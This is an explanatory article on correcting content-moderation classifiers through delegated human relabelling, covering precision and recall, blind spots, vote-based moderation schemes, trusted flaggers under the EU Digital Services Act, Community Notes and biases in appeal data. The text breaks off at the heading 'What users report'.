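# Correcting a content classifier with delegated human relabelling

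## How a content classifier learns from human labels

A content classifier is a learned model that scores how likely an item is to break a stated rule. An item may be a social media post, a comment under a news story, an edit to an encyclopedia or a prompt typed into a chatbot. Website operators rely on these models because people cannot read everything that arrives. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) describes machine-learning classifiers as the first line of moderation on almost all major social media platforms. People mostly review edge cases, hear appeals and, increasingly, label training data.

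When someone thinks a classifier has mislabelled an item, a person can relabel it, which means looking at the item again and confirming or replacing its label. Engineers can then use the result to update the model. Operators often delegate relabelling by giving authority over labels to trusted users, volunteers, outside bodies or other models. An update can remove the errors people complained about but create new ones that nobody has checked for, so an end to the complaints is weak evidence that the classifier has improved.

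### From score to action

*ORES* (Halfaker and Geiger, 2020) describes a service that scored Wikipedia edits within a second or two of a request. A program might request a prediction of whether an edit is damaging and receive "false" with a confidence of 0.90. The service does not act on the edit. The program compares the score with a threshold, the score above which the system acts, and then does what its builder chose, such as undoing the edit or putting it in a queue for a volunteer. Social media companies have more options. They may remove a post, attach a warning to it or push it down in recommendations, according to *Crowdsourcing the curation of the training set for harmful content classifiers* (2025).

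Whoever sets the threshold has to balance two kinds of mistake. A false positive is an acceptable item that the system flags, and a false negative is a rule-breaking item that it misses. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Two measures describe this tradeoff. Precision is the share of flagged items that break the rule, and recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the system flags.

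A bot that undoes edits without human review needs high precision, and Halfaker and Geiger give 90% as an example setting. Volunteers who check every flagged edit by hand can accept much lower precision. At a threshold of 0.299, the English Wikipedia damage model had a recall of 75% and cut the number of edits to read by 88%, although only about one flagged edit in five was damaging.

### Where the score comes from

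In the older and still common design, people label items as violating or acceptable, and training adjusts the model until its scores match those labels as closely as possible. Engineers then test the model on labelled items kept out of training. The English Wikipedia damage model used 19,445 labelled edits, of which 743 were damaging. In the published test figures, the model flagged 412 of the damaging edits, missed 331, and also flagged 713 edits that were fine.

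OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a traditional classifier must infer the policy from examples labelled by people applying it. The model gets no other information about what the operator wants, so if labellers misread a dialect as hostile, the training process cannot distinguish that mistake from the policy.

### A forum with a million posts

A hypothetical forum receives 1,000,000 posts a month, and 1% of them break its rules. Its classifier catches 80% of the violating posts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the acceptable ones.

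| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rules | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Acceptable | 4,950 | 985,050 | 990,000 |
| Total | 12,950 | 987,050 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is 80%. Precision is 8,000 out of 12,950, or about 62%. The classifier wrongly flags only one acceptable post in 200, yet nearly four in ten flags are wrong because acceptable posts outnumber violating ones by 99 to 1. Accuracy is almost useless as a measure here, because a system that flagged nothing would score 99%, barely below the classifier's 99.3%.

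These numbers are invented but plausible. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, drew 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky and judged 2.7% of them unsafe under its policy. Bluesky's own moderation system had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.12 on that sample, so every post it acted on was unsafe, but it missed most of the unsafe posts. The best model they tested with the full written policy had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.67. The recall figures are rough because they are based on fewer than thirty unsafe posts. Still, the forum's classifier would be fairly good by this standard.

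### Errors that form a pattern

The forum's 2,000 missed posts could be spread evenly across everything its members write about, or they could cluster. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 violating posts are in a regional dialect, and the classifier catches only 50 of them. Its recall is then 10% on the dialect and nearly 84% on everything else, but still 80% overall. A slice is a subset of posts that share a feature, such as a dialect, topic or format, and an average over all traffic can hide very poor performance on one slice. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) cites functional tests (small sets of examples, each probing one ability) that exposed such failures in hate-speech classifiers, including trouble with counter-speech, where a writer answers or condemns abuse.

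A blind spot is a recognisable kind of content on which the classifier often errs and which the operator's usual checks do not reveal. The first half of this definition follows *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022), which defines a blind spot as a set of images that a person could describe in words and on which the model does significantly worse than on the rest. A random handful of misclassified images does not qualify, however high its error rate. Plumb and colleagues also warn that if a model judges 90% of pictures of zebras with people correctly, and a search tool returns only the other 10%, the user may conclude that the model fails on all such pictures. To avoid this, the set has to include the items the classifier got right.

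The second half of the definition, that ordinary checks miss the problem, comes from work on a classifier for hateful web pages. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) looked for what they called unknown unknowns, cases where the model is confident and wrong. A firm that passes a hateful page as harmless usually never finds out, whereas a bank eventually learns of a fraud it missed because the customer complains. Checking random pages helps very little. If one page in a thousand is hateful and the classifier misses 5% of those, a reader must go through about 20,000 pages to find a single miss. Misses are more common on the forum, at roughly one in every 490 unflagged posts, but a random check of a hundred would probably still find none.

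Other errors are random. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) found that toxicity models with similar average accuracy contradict one another on individual texts because of training choices as trivial as the random seed. Someone whose post is wrongly removed for this reason has a real grievance, but the error may not be tied to any identifiable kind of content, and relabelling that one post probably does little to prevent errors on others.

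*Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) proposes telling the two apart by comparing errors with the model's own scores. If a classifier gives each of a hundred posts a 90% chance of breaking the rules, and it is well calibrated, about ten should turn out to be acceptable. If forty are acceptable, and most of those are song lyrics, the excess points to a blind spot.

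Some apparent errors are disputes about the rule. Attenberg and colleagues exclude these by assuming that nobody would dispute the true label once it was known, which is often false in moderation. When Majumdar and colleagues labelled their Bluesky posts as safe or unsafe, agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.81 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect). When two of them judged which of two models had decided better on cases where the models disagreed, kappa fell to 0.27. Rules also change. In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled 50,000 posts from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, and a policy revision changed the labels of 10,000 of them. A classifier that still followed the old policy would be wrong on many of those posts, even if it had learned that policy well.

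More labels cannot settle a dispute of this kind. The operator has to specify a reference judgment that it will treat as correct, such as a particular moderator's considered decision. These disputes sometimes lead to a better rule. When Wikipedia's patrollers were asked to label "damaging" edits, they realised that they wanted to treat vandalism and beginners' honest mistakes quite differently. Halfaker and Geiger's team added the distinction to the labelling form and built a separate model to predict whether an edit was made in good faith.

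### Models that take the policy as input

Since about 2023, operators have also used language models as classifiers alongside trained ones, giving the model the written policy together with the item. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the task as estimating the probability that given content C violates a given policy P. This approach is attractive because operators can revise the policy quickly by editing the prompt. *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026) notes that a conventional classifier has to be retrained for every new policy.

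OpenAI released open models of this type, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. It acknowledged that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than these models, and that reasoning from the policy takes time and computing power. In some domains, OpenAI itself therefore runs small, fast classifiers first and passes only the relevant content to its internal reasoning model. On the Bluesky benchmark, one open model processed about 49 posts a minute with the full policy in its prompt. At that rate, the forum's monthly traffic would take two weeks of continuous running, which is feasible for a forum, but processing a very large platform's traffic this way would be a serious expense.

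Accounts from 2026 suggest that developers are combining the two kinds more than replacing one with the other. *Summarize, Judge, Refine* describes language models reviewing advertisements and re-ranking social media content at industrial scale. Neumann and colleagues (2026) say that such models are not yet widely deployed on their own because of cost, bias and weaker performance outside English. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) reports that cost and delay have pushed developers towards language models fine-tuned only for moderation. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of Perspective API, an older tool and the best-known toxicity classifier, and cites falling demand for a standalone tool. Trained classifiers remain inside many larger systems, however.

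A content classifier needs human labels even when it has a written policy. OpenAI trained its internal reasoning model by rewarding it for matching the judgments of human experts. Lu and colleagues also report that a language model given the same post and the same prompt twice may return different answers, so someone has to decide which answer was right. Their own system uses past decisions directly. It retrieves similar cases from a library and counts the label of each sufficiently close case as a vote, so a person who relabels a case changes future decisions without retraining. Corrections therefore take effect quickly, including wrong ones.

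### Why operators delegate relabelling

Volume is the obvious reason. Halfaker and Geiger calculate that reading all 290,000 daily edits across the Wikipedias, at an aggressive ten a minute, would take 483 hours a day. A classifier that filters out nine edits in ten cuts this to about 48 hours, which is still far too much for a small paid team but manageable for a few dozen volunteers. At the same pace, one part-time moderator could check all the forum's flagged posts in 22 hours a month, but reading its full traffic to look for what the classifier missed would take nearly 1,700 hours a month and require a whole department.

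Local knowledge matters at least as much. After an early damage model went live on Italian Wikipedia, a volunteer set up a page where patrollers could report false positives, and within hours they were sorting the reports by theme. One theme was corrections to the verb "to have". The model treated "ha", which means "has" in Italian, as laughter, a common sign of vandalism in many languages. The engineers took the word off the Italian list and admit that they might never have found the fault themselves.

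An operator might also want community members to do the relabelling for the sake of legitimacy, even where paid staff would be faster. Wikimedia Foundation staff do not make editorial decisions about content, so it would have been odd for them to decide alone what counts as damage. Neumann and colleagues argue more generally that moderation includes deliberation and appeal, and that a community loses expertise as well as influence when it stops applying its own rules. They do not measure this loss.

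### When a correction counts as a success

Delegation brings in judgments the operator could not have produced alone. Whether the updated classifier is better for it is an empirical matter, and a correction succeeds if it meets three conditions:

1. It fixes the errors that people reported.
2. It fixes errors of the same kind that nobody reported.
3. It does not add errors in places that go unchecked.

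Each condition needs different evidence. For the first, the operator runs the updated model on the reported items. For the second, the operator needs new items from the same slice that weren't used in the correction, since a model can memorise the reported examples. For the third, the operator samples the rest of the traffic, including posts that neither model flagged. A full test of the Italian fix would check the model on the reported edits, on other edits containing "ha", and on vandalism containing "hahaha", which it should still catch. Halfaker and Geiger say that the new model showed clear improvements, but they don't give separate figures for the three conditions.

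The third condition is the easiest to neglect, because failing it can look like progress. Suppose forum members complain that the classifier flags posts that quote an insult in order to object to it, and the operator responds with a crude update that spares almost anything in quotation marks. Wrong flags fall from 4,950 to 3,950 a month, precision rises from 62% to 64%, and the complaints stop. But abusive members also use quotation marks, and the new model misses 1,000 violating posts a month that the old one caught. Recall drops from 80% to 70%, and missed violations rise from 2,000 to 3,000 a month. The operator would see correct flags fall from 8,000 to 7,000, but could attribute that to a quieter month, since flagged posts alone do not show how many violations got through.

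## Who is given the power to relabel

An operator can give a delegate very different amounts of power. At the least, the delegate can only nominate an item for someone else to decide on. The operator can also let a delegate supply a label that the operator records, settle a dispute between people who labelled an item differently, or change the rule.

Mistakes do more harm as the power grows. On the hypothetical forum, a moderator who reviews ten posts a minute loses about six seconds to a mistaken nomination. A mistaken label can affect many similar posts if engineers train the classifier on it. A mistaken change to the rule can affect any of the month's million posts. A title such as "trusted user" doesn't show which of these powers its holder has.

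### Votes as evidence about a moderator's decision

Many sites treat votes as the decision itself, so that a comment with enough downvotes disappears. The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2016), in *Crowdsourcing moderation without sacrificing quality*, proposed a different use for them, which he called virtual moderation. It works in five steps:

1. The forum picks a moderator whose considered decision will count as correct.
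2. The moderator judges a small number of comments.
3. Members vote on comments as they normally would, and the system records who voted which way.
4. A model learns from the judged comments how each member's votes relate to the moderator's decisions.
5. For every other comment, the model predicts what the moderator would have decided, and the forum acts on the prediction.

The moderator's decision is the reference judgment here, and a vote is only evidence of what that decision would be. Suppose three members could flag each of 200 comments, and a moderator judged them all and hid 40.

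| Member | Flagged, of the 40 hidden | Flagged, of the 160 kept | Effect of a flag on the odds of hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30 (75%) | 16 (10%) | multiplies them by 7.5 |
| Ben | 20 (50%) | 80 (50%) | none |
| Cleo | 4 (10%) | 64 (40%) | multiplies them by 0.25 |

Before anyone votes, the odds that the moderator would hide a comment are 40 to 160, or 0.25. If all three members flag a new comment, the odds become 0.25 × 7.5 × 1 × 0.25, or about 0.47, which is a probability of 32%. A majority vote would hide the comment, but the moderator would probably keep it. If only Ana flags it, the fact that Cleo did not is mild evidence for hiding (a factor of 1.5), and the probability rises to 74%. A majority vote would then keep a comment that the moderator would probably hide. This calculation treats the three votes as independent once the moderator's decision is fixed, and a real model would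 have to allow for members who tend to vote alike.

This prevents a large faction from winning by numbers alone, but the model may learn the moderator's blind spots along with the moderator's standards. If the moderator misreads a regional dialect as hostile, members who understand it will disagree with the moderator on those posts, and the model will learn to discount their labels on the posts they understand better than the moderator does.

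Dai (2016), in *Combining Prediction Technologies to Help Moderate Discussions*, compared this plan with an earlier one by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, in which people bet on what moderators would decide if they reviewed a comment. Dai suggested letting the model set the opening odds. Anyone who thought the model was wrong about a comment could bet against it, and moderators would review the comments that caused the most disagreement. Dai also liked Buterin's idea that every commenter should stake a refundable deposit on the comment being acceptable, partly because people could otherwise use fake accounts to manipulate the model cheaply.

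Commenters on Dai's post disagreed about how much work the trusted moderator would still have to do. Dagon thought that any workable scheme would need far more decisions from trusted evaluators. Christiano replied that he saw no theoretical minimum, since a very expensive moderator might have to judge only a few comments. He may be right about the forum as a whole, but small subsets of comments are a problem. If one comment in twenty is in the dialect, the moderator's 200 decisions cover about ten dialect comments, which is too few to learn whose votes to trust there. Neither post reports a trial.

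Another commenter, moridinamael, argued that the model should give extra weight to a member who agrees with the moderator 99% of the time, even if that member uses the other 1% of their votes to pursue a grudge, because the useful votes would outnumber the malicious ones. That is reasonable for average accuracy, but less reassuring if the malicious votes all fall on one person or one kind of post.

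### What happened when votes counted directly

On Slashdot, a technology news site, members' votes directly changed a comment's score, which ranged from −1 to +5. Readers could hide comments below a chosen score. Members with a good record received five points to use within three days, and each point raised or lowered one comment's score by one. Other members, called meta-moderators, rated these decisions as fair or unfair, which affected whether a moderator would receive points again.

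Lampe and Resnick (2004), in *Slash(dot) and Burn*, analysed two months of Slashdot's logs from 2003. In that time 24,069 people made 293,608 moderation decisions, and paid staff made only 2.4% of them. The limit on points kept power spread out, and no volunteer made more than 164 decisions. Meta-moderators agreed with 92% of the decisions they rated, but with only 77% of those that lowered a score. Only about 2% of moderators received more disagreement than agreement from meta-moderators.

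These figures suggest that thousands of people can apply roughly shared standards. They probably overstate how often independent readers would have agreed, because meta-moderators saw the original decision and the reason for it before giving their own opinion. Lampe and Resnick did not have a separate sample of comments scored by readers who had not seen the moderation.

The system was much worse at repairing mistakes. When at least two-thirds of meta-moderators judged a lowered score unfair, another moderator raised it again only 40% of the time. Moderators reversed 57% of unfair negative decisions on comments with a score of 4 but only 25% at a score of −1, where many readers would no longer see the comment. They also acted on 59% of the comments in the first fifth of a discussion but only 7% of those in the last fifth.

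Late comments may often have been worse, which could justify part of the second gap. Poor quality is a less convincing explanation for the first gap, which covers only decisions that meta-moderators had already called unfair. Lampe and Resnick conclude that low-scoring comments received too little attention, and propose showing moderators any comment that too few of them had seen. Slashdot's delegates could correct these errors but seldom saw them. Virtual moderation would have the same problem, because the model has no data on a comment that receives no votes.

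### Panels for cases where moderators differ

On Reddit, a site made up of separately run discussion communities, volunteer moderators usually write rules together but apply them alone. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) cites two audits of large communities in which pairs of moderators disagreed on 13% and 23% of the comments they both reviewed. Disagreement rose to between 26% and 28% when the audits compared a moderator's fresh judgment with what had happened to the comment. One moderator interviewed for the paper said that colleagues were rarely aware of each other's decisions.

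The Venire system lets moderators send a case to a panel, which decides it by majority vote. Panel members cannot see earlier votes until they have cast their own. A model trained on the moderation log predicts how each member of the team would decide, and recommends a panel when it predicts a majority of less than 70% or predicts that at least 80% of the team would disagree with the moderator handling the case.

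Koshy and colleagues first tested the idea in simulations on 107,620 comments with five toxicity ratings each. The best strategy was to call a panel when the first person's decision conflicted with the predicted majority. Sending about 30% of cases to panels this way brought nearly the same consistency as sending all of them. A harder test used a real rule against rudeness from the Reddit community r/ChangeMyView, and labels from 34 paid participants. In that test, the system had to send about 60% of cases to panels for the same benefit.

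Choosing the most divisive cases hardly improved consistency. When five people are split three to two, a sixth person is almost as likely to side with the minority as with the majority. The team can still use such panels to find where its rule is unclear, and three of the eight moderators in the first interviews thought this could lead to a policy change. But an operator shouldn't expect a panel to find a correct answer where the team does not have one.

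Consistency is also a limited goal. Koshy and colleagues counted a decision as right when it matched the majority of raters, so a team that consistently misread a dialect would have scored well. In their final study, six Reddit moderators tried the system on real cases. Four treated a prediction that matched their own decision as a reason not to call a panel, and one said they would probably go along with a confident model when unsure. If the model has learned a mistake the team shares, its prediction will match the moderator's decision, and the moderator may see no reason to call a panel.

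Moderators also have good reasons not to deliberate. One interviewee, who had a full-time job and a child, said that agreeing "enough" with the other moderator was sufficient and that consensus was not always worth the effort. Another said that a decision reached after three days would come when everyone had already stopped reading the post.

### Choosing where the model may act alone

A delegate can also control a classifier without labelling training data. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) asked people to write rules identifying the kinds of content on which a model was reliable enough to act alone. The rules took the form "if a comment contains this word and the model predicts that it is toxic, trust the model". Everything else would go to human reviewers or a different model.

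The researchers trained the model on 70,000 Wikipedia comments and tested the approach on other Wikipedia comments and on Reddit comments. The model was much less reliable on Reddit, where its precision was only 0.58 even with a threshold of 0.93. When the researchers had earlier run a version of the model on one Reddit community, the moderators asked them to shut it down because it flagged too many acceptable comments.

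The participants were 240 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and the analysis included 234 of them. Each participant searched one of the two datasets and chose at least ten words. One group worked without a model and wrote keyword rules that reported every comment containing a chosen word. The other three groups saw the model's predictions. One of these also saw the words behind each prediction, and another saw both those words and a list of the words that the model relied on most. Participants earned a bonus when toxic comments were reported and lost part of it when acceptable ones were.

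Lai and colleagues found that even these inexperienced participants chose rules that gave higher precision than the model alone on both datasets. On Wikipedia, combining rules with the model also worked better than ordinary keyword rules. Part of the advantage came from words such as "you", which would be useless as keyword rules but helped here because the model could usually distinguish insults from normal uses of the word. On Reddit, however, the combination did no better than keyword rules, and participants who saw a list of the words most important to the model's predictions did worse. The list seems to have led them to choose common swear words that Reddit users also put in harmless comments.

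People can find the regions where a decent model is reliable, but explanations of a poor model may lead them to trust it where it is unreliable. The participants were not moderators and worked only briefly, and real moderators might choose better rules.

The form of the rules imposes a more basic limitation. Each rule selects from comments the model has already flagged, so no set of rules can catch a violation the model missed. Suppose the forum's members mark out a region containing 5,000 of the model's 8,000 correct flags and 1,000 of its 4,950 wrong ones. The classifier can then act alone on those 6,000 flags with a precision of 83%, and a moderator can check the remaining 6,950 in under 12 hours instead of spending 22 hours on all of them. Nearly 4,000 wrong flags now get a human check before anything happens to the comment, but the 2,000 violations the model missed remain undetected.

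### Outside bodies and users' own choices

Under Article 22 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on the duties of online platforms, national regulators can give organisations that point out errors the legal status of trusted flagger. RadioToday's *IMRO gains fast track for music copyright reports* (2026) reports that platforms must give priority to notices from the Irish Music Rights Organisation, which has this status, and deal with them without undue delay, but do not have to remove what it reports. The platform therefore decides what happens to the content a trusted flagger nominates. Trusted flaggers judge content against the law, which may differ from the platform's own rules.

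Regulators had designated 90 trusted flaggers in 22 member states by 6 November 2026, according to *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules* (Jahangir, 2026). They include child protection hotlines, anti-discrimination groups, fact-checkers, copyright holders and a few public bodies. *Geschichten aus dem DSC-Beirat* (Windwehr, 2026) reports that Germany had only four in February 2026, along with two out-of-court bodies that handle moderation disputes between users and platforms. Those bodies come closer to settling a dispute than a flagger does, although under the Act their decisions do not bind the platform. The details of the system were still unsettled in summer 2026, when the European Commission had draft guidelines on trusted flaggers open for comment. *EFF and ARTICLE 19 Submission to the European Commission on the DSA* (York, 2026) describes the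 response of two free-expression groups.

Bluesky lets each user choose who relabels content for them. Since 2024, anyone has been able to run a labelling service that attaches labels such as "rude" or "spoiler" to posts and accounts. Users can subscribe to up to 20 services and choose, for each label, whether to hide the content, show a warning or ignore the label. Bluesky's own moderation service stays switched on in the official app, but an independent labeller affects only its subscribers, who can leave at any time. This limits the harm a bad labeller can do, but it also means that if a service run by dialect speakers corrects Bluesky's errors on their posts, most readers will still see the uncorrected result.

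X, formerly Twitter, uses volunteers to add context instead of labels for rule-breaking. Contributors to its Community Notes programme write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other contributors rate the notes as helpful or not. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Its published method predicts each rating as

rating = μ + i(user) + i(note) + f(user) × f(note)

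where μ is the average rating, i(user) reflects how generous a rater is, and the product of the two f terms captures how well the note fits the rater's viewpoint. The remaining term, i(note), measures approval that viewpoint does not explain. Under the rules in force in 2025, a note normally needed a value of at least 0.40.

Suppose 80% of the people rating notes on X belong to one political camp. A partisan note that pleases 90% of that camp and 10% of the other would get 74% approval, while a note that pleases 70% of both would get 70%. X's method is designed to favour the second note, even though the first would win a simple vote. But a correct note may never appear if one camp refuses to accept it.

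Contributors have to earn the right to write notes by rating other people's notes well, and they can lose it if raters find their own notes unhelpful. In July 2025, X began a pilot that let AI systems write notes too, but people continued to rate the notes. A published note does not remove the post or correct the classifier that looks for rule violations.

### Which judgments reach the classifier

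These arrangements use people's judgments in quite different ways.

| Arrangement | What people may do | Where their judgments go |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual moderation | A moderator supplies reference labels; members vote | Both enter the training data |
| Slashdot | Moderators change scores; meta-moderators rate them | Scores and moderators' eligibility; there is no classifier |
| Venire | Moderators settle cases by vote | The moderation log trains a model that recommends panels |
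| Conditional delegation | People choose where the model acts alone | Rules for using the model, which stays the same |
| Trusted flaggers | Organisations nominate items | Priority review by the platform |
| Bluesky labelling services | Services label items | The settings of users who subscribe |
| Community Notes | Contributors write and rate notes | Ratings train the model that selects notes |

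Of these arrangements, only virtual moderation uses people's judgments directly to train a model that decides what happens to content that breaks the rules. In the others, the judgments trigger a review, change a display or train a model for a different task. An operator can still reuse the results for training, and past decisions are a common source of training data. Koshy and colleagues mention an earlier Reddit tool trained on comments that moderators had removed. In such cases, every moderator has supplied training labels, perhaps without knowing it. The comments left up are a weaker source of labels, since some remain only because no moderator saw them.

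The same thing can happen with trusted flaggers. Article 22 neither requires platforms to train on their notices nor forbids it. If engineers treat every notice as a violation, they give an organisation that was only meant to nominate posts for review the much larger power to label them. Training on the platform's decision after review would be safer, but the data would still over-represent the material that flaggers look for and contain few acceptable posts from which a classifier could learn where the rule stops. Wikipedia's labelling campaigns avoided the confusion between nominating and labelling by openly asking volunteers for training labels.

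### Choosing a delegate

Delegates need to be competent at labelling the specific content they will handle, and a high overall test score can hide a weakness there. A candidate who labels 190 of 200 test posts correctly scores 95%, but if only ten of the posts were in the dialect, the candidate could have mislabelled all ten. The forum would do better to test candidates on 50 dialect posts, both violating and acceptable. Even then, a candidate who labelled 40 correctly could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 67% to 89%. The forum should give the same test to any language model that supplies labels.

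Deciding who should grade the test is difficult. An operator usually looks for dialect speakers because its own moderators misread the dialect, in which case it shouldn't grade candidates by how often they agree with those moderators. Similarly, the Italian patrollers who explained the meaning of "ha" would have failed a test that used the original Wikipedia model's outputs as the correct answers. A few knowledgeable people should label the test posts separately, then discuss any they disagree on.

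Independence is harder to define. The Irish regulator requires trusted flaggers to be independent of online platforms, RadioToday reports, but they can still have a stake in what they report. A music rights organisation, for example, represents songwriters who benefit when infringing copies are removed. Its expertise and its interest come from the same work, so excluding everyone with a stake would also exclude many of the people who know the subject best. Giving flaggers a narrow remit and leaving the decision to someone else can limit the problem.

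The objection is more serious when the trusted flagger is a government body. On 27 October 2026, the European Commission proposed that Frontex, the EU's border agency, should monitor public social media posts and seek trusted flagger status. According to Jahangir, the Commission's reason is that smuggling networks use social media to organise unauthorised border crossings. The digital rights group EFF and 27 other organisations asked for the plan to be withdrawn, and Gullo (2026), in *European Commission Plan to Give Frontex Trusted Flagger Status Is A Threat*, calls it a threat to free speech. Supporters can answer that the platform would still decide what to do about each post, and that Ireland's central bank already has the status. But a platform may find it difficult to refuse a state agency repeatedly, and Frontex would be reporting posts about the activity it exists to police. The objection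 is stronger for a border agency than for a central bank reporting financial scams, because posts that help smugglers may be hard to separate from advice to migrants or criticism of border policy.

Accountability means that someone can find out what a delegate did and ask for reasons. The Digital Services Act requires trusted flaggers to publish a report on their notices at least once a year. A volunteer on a small forum does not need to publish such a report, but the operator should at least be able to list the volunteer's decisions and see how often others overturned them. Anonymous delegates can meet this standard if each has a stable account. It may be necessary to hide the names of people who label threats or extremist material from the public.

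The operator has to be able to take back the authority to relabel. Trusted flagger status in Ireland lasts three years and then requires a new assessment, and the regulator can revoke it sooner. Slashdot's moderation points expired after three days. Short terms let the operator stop relying on someone without accusing them of misconduct.

### One trusted judge or many

A single judge gives a classifier a clear target. If five moderators apply five versions of a rule and engineers combine their labels, the model may learn a compromise that none of the moderators would defend. One person can also explain a pattern of decisions, revise it when the rule changes, and take responsibility for it. Virtual moderation depends on this clarity because the model has to be trained to predict a particular person's decisions.

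Lampe and Resnick point out that one moderator, or even a small team, cannot keep up with a large conversation, and that members may be uncomfortable with one person having so much power. A model that predicts the moderator's judgments solves much of the workload problem, but it makes the concern about power worse because it can apply one person's misreading to a million posts. Jury learning makes the choice of whose labels a model should follow visible, but an operator still makes that choice.

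Adding judges helps when their mistakes are independent. If three people each decide correctly 80% of the time, a majority vote is correct about 90% of the time. But voting lowers accuracy when most of them misunderstand a slice of the content. If each is correct on only 40% of dialect posts, the majority is correct on about 35%. When the judges all make the same mistakes, a panel of three gives the same labels as one judge and costs three times as much.

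The number of judges therefore matters less than whether any of them understands the content. For training, one named judge or a small group that discusses its decisions is probably the better source of reference judgments. Many members can then supply votes as evidence, as Christiano proposed. The operator also needs outsiders who know particular slices of the content to check the reference judgments. If a rule is contested, a panel should decide what it means before the operator collects thousands of labels.

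### Limiting, recording and withdrawing authority

The forum's operator could begin by letting a dialect speaker label posts in that dialect under one rule, up to 200 a week, for six months. The labels would stay in a holding area until a second person had checked a sample. The delegate could propose a change to the rule but not make it, and could not label their own posts or posts by anyone they were in a dispute with. These restrictions slow down a good delegate, but they also limit the damage a careless or compromised one can do, and the operator can relax them as evidence accumulates.

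Each decision needs a record that somebody else can use later. It should contain the item as the delegate saw it, the old and new labels, the delegate's account, the time, the reason, and the versions of the rule and the model then in use. Without the rule version, an operator cannot tell a mistaken label from one that was right before the policy changed. The log should also show which labels went into each training run.

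An operator that withdraws a delegate's power to relabel must also deal with the labels the delegate has already supplied. If complaints lead the operator to recheck a random 60 of a delegate's 600 labels and 12 are wrong, the error rate is probably between 12% and 32%. That means roughly 70 to 190 of the 600 labels are bad, so the operator has good reason to recheck the rest. In a system that looks up past cases, like Lu and colleagues', deleting a bad label stops its influence immediately. In a trained classifier, bad labels continue to have an effect until engineers retrain it without them or return to an earlier version.

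Complaints alone should not end a delegate's authority, since people whose posts come down have a motive to complain. Under the Digital Services Act, a regulator that finds legitimate reasons to investigate a trusted flagger suspends its status during the investigation and lets the organisation respond before revoking it. A forum can similarly pause new labels, check a sample and hear the delegate's explanation. It should also have a second competent person ready to take over. If the only dialect speaker loses access and nobody replaces them, dialect posts go back to moderators who cannot read them well, and the original errors can return unnoticed.

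## Which decisions get reviewed

Even a delegate who reads a dialect perfectly can correct only the decisions they are shown. The classifier on the hypothetical forum makes a million decisions a month, and a moderator with two spare days can reread about 10,000 of them. How the operator picks those 10,000 determines which errors it can find, and therefore which errors later training can remove.

### Labels that depend on the decision

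Statisticians call labels selective when a past decision determines whether anyone learns the right answer. *The Selective Labels Problem* illustrates this with bail. A court finds out whether a defendant will fail to return only if the judge releases them, so a researcher comparing an algorithm with the judge has no outcome for anyone the judge jailed. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, makes the general point that the data for judging a new system come from the system it is meant to improve. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists social media moderation, medical testing, hiring and credit among the fields with this problem.

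In moderation, the mistakes that go unreviewed are mostly abusive posts that stay up. An author has a reason to object when an acceptable post is removed but not when an abusive one stays up, so the operator learns about the abusive post only if a reader reports it.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) say in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard statistical corrections often fail here, even when no hidden factors influenced the decisions. A common correction gives extra weight to the kinds of item that reviewers seldom see, but it cannot help with kinds they never see, because there are no reviewed examples to weight.

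In moderation, unlike in bail decisions, the missing labels can be obtained, although they are expensive. The forum can pay someone to read an unflagged post and find out whether it broke the rules, but nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

### What appeals show

Suppose 10% of the forum's wrongly flagged authors appeal, and 2% of the rightly flagged ones do.

| | Posts in a month | Appeals |
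|---|---|---|
| Acceptable, flagged | 4,950 | 495 |
| Violating, flagged | 8,000 | 160 |
| Violating, not flagged | 2,000 | 0 |

Reviewers see 655 posts and overturn 495 decisions, or 76%, but only 38% of all flags are wrong. If engineers retrain on the appeals as though they were typical, the model learns that posts like those it flags are three times as likely to be acceptable as violating, when most are actually violating. Every changed label also goes from violating to acceptable, so the model becomes more lenient and no appeals counteract the shift.

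The operator could partly correct this by weighting the appeals. Because wrongly flagged authors appeal five times as often, each appeal from a rightly flagged author should count five times as much. The operator can't learn that ratio from the appeals, so it has to check a random sample of flagged posts, including those whose authors didn't appeal. Weighting still can't account for the 2,000 posts the classifier missed.

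Some groups may also appeal much less than others. If 250 of the wrong flags are on posts in the regional dialect, and only 2% of those authors appeal, reviewers get five such cases a month among nearly 500 and would have little reason to suspect a pattern.

The same arithmetic applies to official statistics. The Digital Services Act requires all but small platforms to let users contest moderation decisions, and to publish how many complaints they received and how many decisions they reversed. The forum would publish a reversal rate of 76%. If rightly flagged authors appealed as readily as wrongly flagged ones, the rate would be 38% with the same classifier. A high rate can therefore mean that the classifier is bad, or that people with weak cases tend not to appeal. Reversal rates are a poor basis for comparing two platforms unless someone also checks a random sample of each one's flags.

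The Act's complaint procedure also covers people who reported a post that the platform declined to act on. Their complaints can expose missed violations, but only ones that somebody had already reported.

### What users report

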